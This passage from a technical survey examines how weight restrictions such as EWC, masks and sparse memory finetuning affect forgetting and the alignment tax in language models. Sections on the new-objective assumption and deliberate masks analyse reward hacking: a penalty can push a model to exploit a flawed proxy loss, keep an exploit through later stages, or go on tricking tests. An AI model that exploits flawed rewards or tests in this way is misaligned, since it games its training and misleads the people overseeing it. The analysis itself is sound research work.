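Setting both derivatives to zero gives $10a = 0.1b = 2-a-b$. Hence $b = 100a$ and $111a = 2$, so the optimum is at about $(0.018, 1.80)$. The old-task loss is about 0.16, and the sum of the weights is 0.18 short of 2. The network has learned most of the new task while doing about 3% as much damage to the old one as plain training did.

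EWC does better because it penalizes changes to the two weights unequally. A uniform penalty with the average coefficient, 5.05, would put both weights at about 0.28. The old-task loss would then be 0.41 and the new-task error 1.43, both worse than under EWC.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real networks. They created a sequence of tasks by shuffling the pixels of handwritten digit images in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task properly, while EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the next task.

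They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, giving each game a maximum of one point for human-level play. Agents trained without EWC totaled less than one point across all ten games. EWC let agents learn several games, though their total was lower than ten networks trained separately, one per game, would have scored.

To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise confined to weights that the Fisher estimate rated as irrelevant lowered the score as much as noise that was smaller on the important weights. Noise on truly irrelevant weights would have been harmless, so EWC underestimates the importance of some weights and constrains them too little.

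The quality of the estimate also depends on how the software computes $F_i$. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five methods on a set of small images split into five tasks. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact calculation on all the old data, and between 83.3% and 83.8% with the three cruder approximations. On a simpler set of digit images, a shortcut used in popular software libraries matched the exact method only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was orders of magnitude larger. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that computed $F_i$ differently may therefore get almost no protection against forgetting.

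The size of language models is a further obstacle, because EWC has to store a copy of the old weights and a Fisher value for each of them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, reduce this storage by applying the penalty to a single LoRA correction that all tasks share. They tested this on image recognition with a pretrained vision model. After ten tasks, adding the penalty to LoRA raised accuracy from 83.0% to 87.9%. It also raised their measure of stability on old tasks from 87.6 to 94.5, and lowered their measure of learning on new tasks only from 98.9 to 98.0.

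Low rank alone therefore left a good deal of forgetting. A Fisher estimate computed only once, on the pretrained model, brought accuracy to just 83.9%. According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier applications of EWC to large language models used such fixed estimates.

Even an accurate penalty reduces the network's capacity for new tasks, because each completed task makes more of the weights harder to change. *NORACL* (2026) derives that, in a network of fixed size trained with EWC, the share of a new task's information that the network can store falls as a power law in the number of tasks.

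### Locking weights completely

A hard mask is the limiting case in which the springs become rigid. In the two-weight example, freezing $a$ and training only $b$ leads to $(0,2)$, with no new-task error and an old-task loss of 0.2. Freezing $b$ instead leads to $(2,0)$ and an old-task loss of 20. Choosing which weight to freeze at random gives an average old-task loss of 10.1, twice the loss with no mask. Freezing weights can therefore make forgetting worse if the weights left to train are the ones that matter most to the old task.

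*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a study of radar signals, describes PackNet, a method that locks the largest of the weights that are still free after each task and leaves the rest for later tasks. The number of free weights shrinks geometrically. If each task locks half of the remaining free weights, less than 0.1% of all weights are free after ten tasks.

Hard attention to the task (HAT) learns a mask for each task during training. The mask is a set of gates on the network's units that start soft and become nearly binary. Later tasks can reuse weights from earlier ones, but they cannot change the weights between units that earlier tasks need. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (2018) reports that HAT generally uses much less of the network than the 25% or 50% that PackNet used.

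*A continual learning survey* (2019) credits such methods with maximal stability, because the weights of an old task do not change. But the network's output on that task is guaranteed to stay the same only if it applies the task's mask. A chatbot is not told which task a question belongs to. Without the right mask, the network uses the frozen weights together with new ones, which can change its output.

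### Sparse memory finetuning

A language model can do without task labels if the input determines which weights it uses. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward blocks apply all their weights to every token. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaces one of these blocks with a memory table in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table has a million slots, each with a key and a value, which are lists of numbers learned in training. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the 32 slots with the best-matching keys and outputs a weighted sum of their values. Four such lookups run in parallel, so each token reads at most 128 slots.

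Training only the slots that a new text reads is not selective enough, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore look for slots that the new text reads often and other texts rarely. Before training, they run 1,000 batches of general pretraining text through the model and record which slots each batch reads. At each training step, they count the reads $c(i)$ of every slot $i$ in the current batch and compute the score

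$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1},$$

where $|B| = 1{,}000$ is the number of background batches and $n_i$ is the number of them that read slot $i$. The formula is TF-IDF, which search engines use to find words that are characteristic of a document.

For example, a slot that accounts for 1% of the current reads but appears in all 1,000 background batches scores $0.01 \times \log 1 = 0$. A slot with only 0.1% of the reads that appears in just nine background batches scores $0.001 \times \log(1001/10) \approx 0.0046$ and ranks higher.

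The last step is to update only the values of the $t$ slots with the highest scores. All the slots that the model reads for the text still contribute to the output, but the rest of the model, including the unselected slots, stays frozen. The selection is repeated for each batch. Lin and colleagues used $t = 500$ for single facts and $t = 10{,}000$ for passages from documents.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, one after another, each in many paraphrases. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting by the model's F1 score, or word overlap with the correct answer, on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. F1 fell by 89% with full finetuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning. The methods had learned the new facts about equally well, so undertraining does not explain the difference.

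Further comparisons indicate that the choice of slots mattered. Updating every slot the batch read led to more forgetting, as did choosing the same number of slots by raw read counts. The model with the memory layer forgot far more when it was fully finetuned, so the layer alone does not protect against forgetting.

However, Lin and colleagues chose the best optimizer for each method, which was plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the others. When all methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin.

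Two follow-ups by one group tried the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a standard model without memory layers. The first, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), replaced some feed-forward blocks with new memory layers and trained these on general instructions until the model recovered. It also tried a new score for memory slots, based on how much each slot contributes to the KL divergence between slot use in the current batch and in background text. With the new score, the model kept its old abilities better in one of two tests and worse in the other.

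In the second, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared adding the memory in place of the original blocks with adding it alongside them. They trained the model on medical exam questions and measured forgetting by its accuracy on TriviaQA and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better.

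| Method | Medical exam accuracy (points) | TriviaQA accuracy (points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added memory, KL score | +2.5 | −0.4 | −3% |
| Added memory with trainable scale, KL score | +3.4 | −3.3 | 0% |
| Replaced blocks, KL score | +1.0 | −7.7 | +26% |
| LoRA | +4.6 | −6.3 | +18% |
| Full finetuning | +5.4 | −9.3 | +44% |

Adding memory was clearly better than replacing the original blocks. The comparison with LoRA is less conclusive than Lin and colleagues' because the sparse method learned only about half as much as LoRA. When Gupta and colleagues also let the model adjust how strongly the memory contributed, it gained 3.4 points on the medical exam but lost 3.3 on TriviaQA. Some of the apparent protection against forgetting may therefore come from learning less. Stopping a LoRA run at a gain of 2.5 points would test this. Each score comes from only 1,000 questions, so its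 sampling error is about 1.5 points.

The number of trainable weights is a poor explanation for these results. Over the whole run, the sparse method could change about 44 million memory values, compared with about 9 million weights for LoRA. It changed at most 1.4 million in any one step, and each value affects only the inputs that read its slot, while a LoRA correction affects every input. Gupta and colleagues suggest this locality as the reason for the lower forgetting, but they did not test it separately from the initial training of the memory layers. (Forgetting may also depend on how far the model's behaviour moves, as measured by KL divergence, more than on which weights move.)

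### Choosing which 10% to train

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength*, compared several choices of trainable directions at the same size, including a random one. Their method, SyCo, starts from a LoRA adapter trained on one task and adapts it to another without correct answers for the new task. It writes the adapter as a sum of components,

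$$\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top,$$

and ranks them by the size of the coefficient $\sigma_j$. The 90% with the largest coefficients stay fixed. SyCo resets the coefficients of the remaining 10% to zero and trains those components on the new task.

Zhang and colleagues call the two ends of this ranking the "gradient-tail" and "gradient-head", although the ranking uses coefficients, not gradients. They report accuracy on ten new tasks and on altered inputs from eight familiar tasks.

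| Trainable components | New tasks | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% with the smallest coefficients ("tail") | 78.01% | 85.37% |
| Random 10% | 76.51% | 84.24% |
| 10% with the largest coefficients ("head") | 74.86% | 83.60% |
| No restriction | 74.37% | 82.75% |

The tail beat the random choice by 1.5 points on new tasks and 1.1 on altered inputs, and the random choice beat the head by about 1.7 and 0.6 points. The choice of directions therefore had some effect, but the random mask also produced more than half of the improvement over unrestricted training. A rule based on the loss's sensitivity to each weight scored 77.30% and 85.65%, so the tail is not reliably the best choice.

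These figures all measure success on the target task. Zhang and colleagues did not test how much of the original task each adapted model retained, and they note that keeping components fixed does not guarantee that the old behaviour survives.

SyCo's training signal comes largely from the model's own predictions, which serve as a proxy for the correct answers. Without the restriction, accuracy on altered inputs rose and then declined as adaptation continued, much as true reward does when a proxy is overoptimized. With the restriction, accuracy reached a higher and more stable level. This is weak evidence that limiting an update can help when the training signal is imperfect. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare the runs at equal proxy loss or equal KL divergence, so the restriction may only have delayed the decline.

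The method relies on a separate controller, rather than the restriction, to deal with bad signals, since restricting where updates occur "does not prevent misleading predictions from driving changes". The controller changes the learning rate according to several signs of reliability. Replacing it with a fixed rate lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on new tasks and 1.4 on altered inputs.

### The assumption that the new objective is correct

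EWC, masks and sparse memory are all designed to lower the new task's loss with little harm to old tasks. They don't correct flaws in that loss, and exploiting a flaw may be the way to lower it that harms old tasks least.

A third weight, $c$, can represent an exploit in the worked example. The old task does not depend on $c$, so the Fisher value of $c$ is 0. The new proxy loss is $\tfrac12(a+b+c-2)^2$, but the true loss is still $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$ because only $a$ and $b$ contribute to the intended task.

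Plain gradient descent from the origin raises all three weights to $2/3$, which brings the proxy loss to zero and reduces the true loss from 2 to about 0.22. With the EWC penalty, the optimum is $(0,0,2)$, the only point where the proxy loss, the old-task loss and the penalty are all zero. The true loss there is 2, the same as before training. The network has learned none of the intended task, and tests of the old task would not reveal this.

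The penalty makes the outcome worse than plain training because it penalizes honest learning but not the exploit. The effect grows with time, because gradient descent first raises $b$ and $c$ to nearly 1 each, and the penalty then slowly pulls $b$ back towards 0 while $c$ increases to compensate. A hard mask that freezes only $a$ would stop at $(0,1,1)$, with a true loss of 0.5, which is also worse than plain training.

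This result depends on the exploit doing little harm to performance on the old task. If $c$ had a Fisher value of 10, the penalized optimum would put it at only 0.018, and the model would rely almost entirely on $b$. Protecting old tasks can therefore block an exploit that needs weights those tasks also need. The weights could overlap in this way if the old data include situations in which the exploit would count as a mistake, but the method doesn't ensure this.

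An experiment with deliberately corrupted data shows the same weakness in a trained network. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) used EWC to train a network on five digit-recognition tasks, and mislabelled about 1% of the training images in the later tasks according to a consistent rule. The EWC penalty preserved accuracy on ordinary images from the first task at about 98%, the same as without the corruption. But the network also learned the false rule and applied it to altered images from the first task.

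Continual learning can also preserve errors from earlier training. In *ErrorEraser*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that the main methods assume everything a model has learned is beneficial. They trained networks with EWC, HAT and a rehearsal method on a first task with some wrong labels, followed by tasks with correct ones. These networks forgot more of the first task and learned the later tasks less well than networks trained on clean labels.

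EWC may therefore protect an exploit when a model is trained in several stages. After the stage with the flawed loss, the developers would compute new Fisher values that include that stage. The second derivative of the flawed loss with respect to $c$ is 1, so the next penalty would contain the term $\tfrac12(c-2)^2$. If they then noticed the exploit and added $\tfrac12 c^2$ to the loss to remove it, training would settle at $c = 1$, with half of the exploit still in place.

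## Whether forgetting depends on which weights change or how far behaviour changes

Elastic weight consolidation, masks and sparse memory finetuning are all meant to prevent forgetting by controlling which weights change. Reinforcement learning often causes little forgetting without any such control. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average drop in score on the other tasks and on tests of mathematics and safety. Supervised fine-tuning on the puzzles raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on that task by 25.5 points and lowered its average score elsewhere by 36.4 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points without lowering the average elsewhere.

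Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting because it changes fewer weights, or less important ones. Alternatively, it may change the model's behaviour less, whichever weights it uses. Developers should look for the right weights to freeze if the first explanation is correct, but if the second is, freezing weights helps only when it keeps the model's output probabilities close to what they were before training.

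### The small subnetwork

The argument that forgetting depends on which weights change starts from a measurement by Mukherjee and colleagues. They found that reinforcement learning left at least 68.5% of weights unchanged, compared with at most 15% for supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that this may be why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities, but they did not measure forgetting.

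They tested whether it is enough to train only the weights that change in an ordinary run. They repeated ordinary runs with all other weights frozen, using DPO and PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps.

| Training and test | All weights trained | Only the subnetwork trained |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, law-school logic puzzles | 21.3 | 24.8 |
| DPO, average of five reasoning tests | 40.3 | 41.9 |
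| PRIME, 500 mathematics problems | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| PRIME, hardest of those problems | 40.3 | 45.5 |

The masked models did at least as well on every test, though a gain of 2.4 points on 500 problems is close to the sampling error. Their final weights were also close to those of the original runs. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and with PRIME 90.5% did, while all agreed to within 0.0001.

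Most of this agreement comes from weights that neither run changed. If the ordinary runs left as many weights unchanged as the published DPO and PRIME models did (81% and 77%), only about two-thirds of the weights that changed ended at matching values for DPO, and about three-fifths for PRIME.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether masks can reduce forgetting. Mukherjee and colleagues could construct the mask only after a complete unrestricted training run, and training with it produced almost the same model as that run. The masked model therefore probably forgot roughly as much as the unrestricted one.

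How many weights change also depends more on the training data than on the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

### What rounding hides

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight stays the same until the underlying change exceeds about 0.00006. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate near 0.000001, so a weight may need dozens of steps in one direction before its stored value changes.

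In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning training in float32, which has about seven significant digits. The models performed identically, but the weight updates were no longer sparse. The weights that had seemed unchanged in bfloat16 had been changing by amounts too small for that format to record.

The measured sparsity also depends on what counts as a changed weight. Mukherjee and colleagues used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counted as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* counts a weight as changed whenever its stored value differs. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, 54% of weights were unchanged by this measure, while *Sparsity Curse*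 (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77% for the same model using the fixed tolerance.

A large gap therefore remains between the two kinds of training, and rounding alone does not explain it. According to *The Path Not Taken*, the structure of the pretrained network steers reinforcement learning towards certain weights, and rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. At a higher learning rate, more changes were large enough to survive rounding, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

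Some of the evidence for such steering comes from five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. Of the weights in one attention matrix that at least one of two runs changed, both runs changed 58%, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes also tended to avoid "principal" weights, which are the largest entries in an approximation of the matrix built from its few dominant patterns. Reinforcement learning left those patterns almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them considerably.

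*The Path Not Taken* also reports a causal test, in which the researchers rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the network's outputs. After training, the locations of changes in those layers overlapped with the original run's only at chance level, while the overlap in other layers stayed high. But some of this drop follows from relabelling, because if two attention heads swap places, the same functional change appears at different positions in the matrix. The test shows that the pattern of changed entries depends on how the network is laid out, which makes it less likely that those entries have a special role in preserving abilities.

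### Same places, different directions

Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained separately with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. In nearly every layer, the two updates were almost orthogonal. They could still have changed many of the same weights. For example, the updates $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ are orthogonal, but both change the first two weights. Models can evidently reach similar mathematical ability through quite different changes, so a mask may not need to allow one particular set of changes.

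They also averaged the weights of such pairs. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored 76.3% on average on a mathematics test, but the model with their averaged weights scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model both had started from. Each sparse update improved the starting model on its own, but adding half of each made it worse, so a sparse change can have a large effect on behaviour.

Averaging two supervised models of that size raised the score from 58.5% to 71.9%. The contrast is less clear in smaller models, where averaging two supervised models lowered the score by 3.7 points.

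Wu and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a method that considers how much each weight affects a model's outputs. When two updates moved a weight in opposite directions, they kept the change from the model whose outputs were more sensitive to that weight, as measured by Fisher information. The mathematics score reached 70.8% with this rule and 63.5% without it, so knowing how much a weight affected the outputs was more useful than knowing whether it had changed.

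### Behavioural distance on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues measured behavioural change directly. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, using many hyperparameter settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities, even with no KL penalty. The quantity that best predicted forgetting was the forward KL divergence,

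$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the trained one. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over responses from the trained policy, whereas forward KL averages over responses from the starting policy. It is large when the trained policy has become unlikely to give answers that the starting policy often gave. Measuring it requires no data from old tasks.

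To run enough experiments, they built a toy task called ParityMNIST from images of handwritten digits. The network has to give a label of the right parity, so for a picture of a 4, any even digit is correct. They first trained a small three-layer network on this task and on classifying pictures of clothing. Then they trained it further on the digit task alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

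The task has many perfect solutions at different distances from the starting policy. Suppose that, given a 4, the starting network assigns 16% probability to each even label and 4% to each odd one. One trained network raises each even label to 19.8% and lowers each odd one to 0.2%. Another gives 98.2% to the label 0 and 0.2% to every other label. Both are right 99% of the time, but their forward KL divergences from the starting network are 0.43 and 3.11.

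Supervised fine-tuning can push a network towards a solution far from its original behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues tested two sets of supervised labels. One labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the other randomly assigned 0 or 4 to even digits and 1 or 5 to odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. Across about 500 trained networks and intermediate checkpoints per method, forgetting plotted against forward KL followed a single curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.96.

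They then constructed an "oracle" set of labels. For each image, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed the labels of the wrong parity, rescaled the rest to sum to one and sampled a label. In the example above, each even label would have a probability of 20%. The sampled labels come from the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting one. Supervised fine-tuning on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning caused as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. These results are better evidence that the target behaviour affects forgetting than a correlation would be, because only the labels differed between the supervised runs.

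Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the toy task:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, the direction used in RLHF | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

This comparison is from a very small network. In the language models, forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute partly to noisy estimates of both KL and accuracy.

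### Why reinforcement learning stays close

There is a simple mathematical reason for reinforcement learning to find nearby solutions. Let $p$ be the current distribution over responses to a prompt, and let $S$ be the set of responses that pass a pass-or-fail check. For any distribution $q$ that produces only passing responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

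The last term does not depend on $q$, so the closest such distribution is $p(\cdot \mid S)$, which discards the failures and keeps the passing responses in their existing proportions. A policy-gradient step pushes the policy towards this distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated steps lead to the fully successful policy closest to the starting one, under idealized conditions that neural networks do not meet exactly.

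The argument relies on the model learning from its own current responses, known as on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science questions with four methods. GRPO and a simpler method that rewards correct responses without penalizing wrong ones use on-policy data, and both caused little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO trained on responses from other models and caused more. SimPO also learns from wrong answers, so negative examples do not explain why some methods preserve old abilities better.

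Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not if the starting model generated all the answers once, before training.

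That last result is some evidence against the location hypothesis. Training on the starting model's own correct answers is much like the supervised method that left 91% of weights unchanged in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments. If sparse updates protected old abilities, this method should cause little forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting. However, the two groups used different models and settings, and neither measured sparsity and forgetting in the same run.

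### Where KL divergence predicts poorly

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL explanation on their two smallest models. Over 18 combinations of model, task and training method, forward KL had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, so it accounted for only 27% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$). GRPO had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six comparisons. Among the supervised runs, a higher KL did not always come with more forgetting. After general-knowledge training on its own answers, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. After training on a larger model's answers, it had a higher KL of 48.4 but lost only 28.9 points.

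KL values from different tasks were even harder to compare. On the arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.2-1B reached a KL of 70.6 under GRPO without any forgetting. On general knowledge, Qwen-2.5-1.5B trained on its own answers reached a KL of only 3.0 but lost 14 points. Long responses may inflate the KL, because small differences add up over many tokens. Taking the logarithm of KL raises the correlation over the 18 results to about 0.62, so the scale explains only part of why the relationship is weak.

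A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning may cause forgetting, even with on-policy data, when a task is unlike anything the model can already do. The simulation used bell curves in place of language-model outputs, with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new peak towards its target and left the old one almost intact, but it began to disturb the old peak when the target was far away.

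### How weight changes become behavioural changes

Location and behavioural distance are closely connected. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for the prompts in question. *The Path Not Taken* uses this relation to derive a limit on weight changes from a limit on KL. With a Fisher value of 10, a weight that moves by 0.1 adds about 0.05 to the divergence. With a Fisher value of 0.01, a weight that moves by 1 adds only 0.005. The second weight has moved ten times as far and changed behaviour a tenth as much. Counting changed weights ignores this difference.

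Forgetting depends on behaviour on old-task prompts, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on new-task prompts. Their measure should predict forgetting well only when the same weight changes affect behaviour on both sets of prompts. Elastic weight consolidation correctly uses Fisher values from the old task, but it treats weights as independent and assumes they change little. These approximations may explain why Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting only moderately well in the toy task, where some learning rates were high.

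### When a lower score does not mean lost knowledge

All these studies infer forgetting from a fall in test scores, but a model may still hold knowledge that it fails to produce. Palit, Draye and colleagues studied this "spurious forgetting" with invented biographies in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026). They taught a small transformer facts about two groups of people, drawing each group's answers from a different half of the possible answers. Then they trained it only on new people whose answers came from the second group's half.

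Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered and later declined slowly. The model never saw those facts again, so they must have survived the collapse. Early in training, the new facts all push the model towards the same half of the answers, even on old questions. Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 8, its closest rival in the same half scores 5, and the best answer in the half favoured by the new facts scores 4. Adding 5 to every score in the favoured half makes a wrong answer win with 9, but the correct answer still outscores its rivals in its own half.

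The recovery depends on normalization, a step in which the network rescales its internal state to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the information that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change in scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

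They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. They removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model did at the same accuracy on new ones. When the new facts were about real products, recall of old facts never recovered during training, but the same edit restored most of them.

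These experiments show that one direction in each matrix can hide many facts at once. Such a direction can run through many weights, so a mask on individual weights is poorly suited to blocking it. Slower training may not help either. In the small transformer, the collapse was deepest at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts whatever the learning rate, so a restriction that slows learning could prolong it. The experiments cover factual recall under supervised training, so they do not show how much of the alignment tax is recoverable.

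### Consequences for deliberate masks

*The Path Not Taken* compares masks chosen before training. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal weights only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
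| All but the principal weights | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or small weights | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random, same share in each layer | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The mask that trains only non-principal or small weights scored 0.9 points higher than a random mask of the same size, and later 1.5 points higher, but almost all of the later gap comes from one of the four tests. It also came closest to matching the rise in KL divergence of the unrestricted run, so it is a good way to imitate full training with fewer weights. The study did not measure forgetting, but if KL predicts it, this mask should protect old abilities hardly better than no mask. Training only the principal weights slowed the rise in KL but also gave the lowest scores, so any protection might come from learning less.

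A deliberate mask should reduce forgetting to the extent that it limits behavioural change on the prompts developers care about, while still letting the model learn the new task. Sparse memory finetuning could plausibly do this, because each trained value affects only the inputs that read its slot. Low-rank updates and fixed masks on ordinary weights don't guarantee that behavioural change stays limited, because the trained weights affect almost every input. A fair test would compare masked and unmasked models at the same new-task score, and measure both forgetting and KL on old prompts.

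Keeping behaviour close to the starting policy may still preserve an exploit. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses to a programming problem solve it honestly, 2% trick the tests and the rest fail. The closest policy that always passes keeps the 5:1 ratio of honest solutions to hacks, so about 17% of its responses are hacks. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log(1/0.12) \approx 2.12$. The closest policy that always solves the problem honestly is slightly further away, at $\log(1/0.10) \approx 2.30$.

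## Restricted parameter updates and the alignment tax

A restriction can lower the alignment tax simply by making a model learn less. It is useful only if the model keeps more of its general ability than an equally well-aligned model trained without the restriction.

### The trade-off between reward and old abilities

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how other abilities changed as RLHF raised the reward of OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it to follow instructions, then ran ten rounds of a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on commonsense questions rose at first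 and then fell.

Lin and colleagues next tried several standard remedies, including early stopping, a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, LoRA, and a penalty on changes in the output probabilities. All of them reduced the tax but also lost some reward. The best compromise was model averaging, which restricts nothing during training. It mixes the weights from before and after RLHF, $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta$, where a larger $\alpha$ keeps more of the RLHF model. They plotted reward against test scores for different strengths of these remedies. At equal reward, averaging had higher test scores than nearly all the others, including LoRA.

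LoRA held back learning more when applied only to the feed-forward blocks than when it also covered the attention layers. On the feed-forward blocks alone, ranks from 16 to 512 were tested, and only rank 512 reached a reasonable reward. With the attention layers included, rank 16 was enough.

Some of the weight changes made by RLHF seem to have improved neither the reward nor performance on old tasks. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first third of the network's layers with their pre-RLHF weights and left the rest unchanged, both the reward and the scores on old tasks improved. This is better evidence than the LoRA results for treating some weights differently, although Lin and colleagues did not test freezing those layers during training.

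The experiment did not measure reward hacking. It measured alignment by the same reward model score that training had maximized, so a model that had learned to exploit the reward model would have looked well aligned. The restricted models also trained on high-scoring responses that an unrestricted run had already collected. If those responses contained an exploit, the restricted models could learn it without having to discover it, so the experiment could not test whether a restriction makes exploits harder to discover.

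### Merging at every step

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, moved the averaging inside training. Their main optimizer, OnDARE, replaces the ordinary step $\Delta\theta^{(t)}$ with

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + (1-\alpha)\,F\big(\Delta\theta^{(t)}\big) + \alpha\,F\big(\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}\big).$$

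$F$ keeps each entry with a fixed probability and sets the others to zero. The last term moves the weights slightly further in the direction that supervised fine-tuning moved them from their pretrained values. The best $\alpha$ was only about 0.0000005, but this happens at every step.

Lu and colleagues trained three models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters by DPO. Compared with DPO using the usual AdamW optimizer, OnDARE raised the average over twelve ability benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.3 points. It also raised the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, by 0.12 to 0.24. LoRA changed the benchmark average by between −0.1 and +0.6 points and lowered the MT-Bench score in two of the three models. The study did not compare models at equal levels of alignment, but OnDARE's advantage over AdamW does not depend on such matching because OnDARE improved both measures.

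However, there was hardly any alignment tax to reduce. Ordinary DPO raised the models' benchmark averages by 0 to 1.1 points. Some individual abilities did decline. The smallest model's score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5, and with OnDARE it fell 1.7 points further.

On the smallest model, training remained stable even when $F$ discarded 99.95% of the entries in each update. Because the retained entries change at every step, far more than 0.05% of the weights change over a whole run, unlike under a fixed mask. Dropping entries seems to account for only part of the benefit. A baseline that drops random parts of the gradient without merging gained 0.3 points on the smallest model, compared with 0.5 for OnDARE, and 0.2 points on the largest, compared with 1.3.

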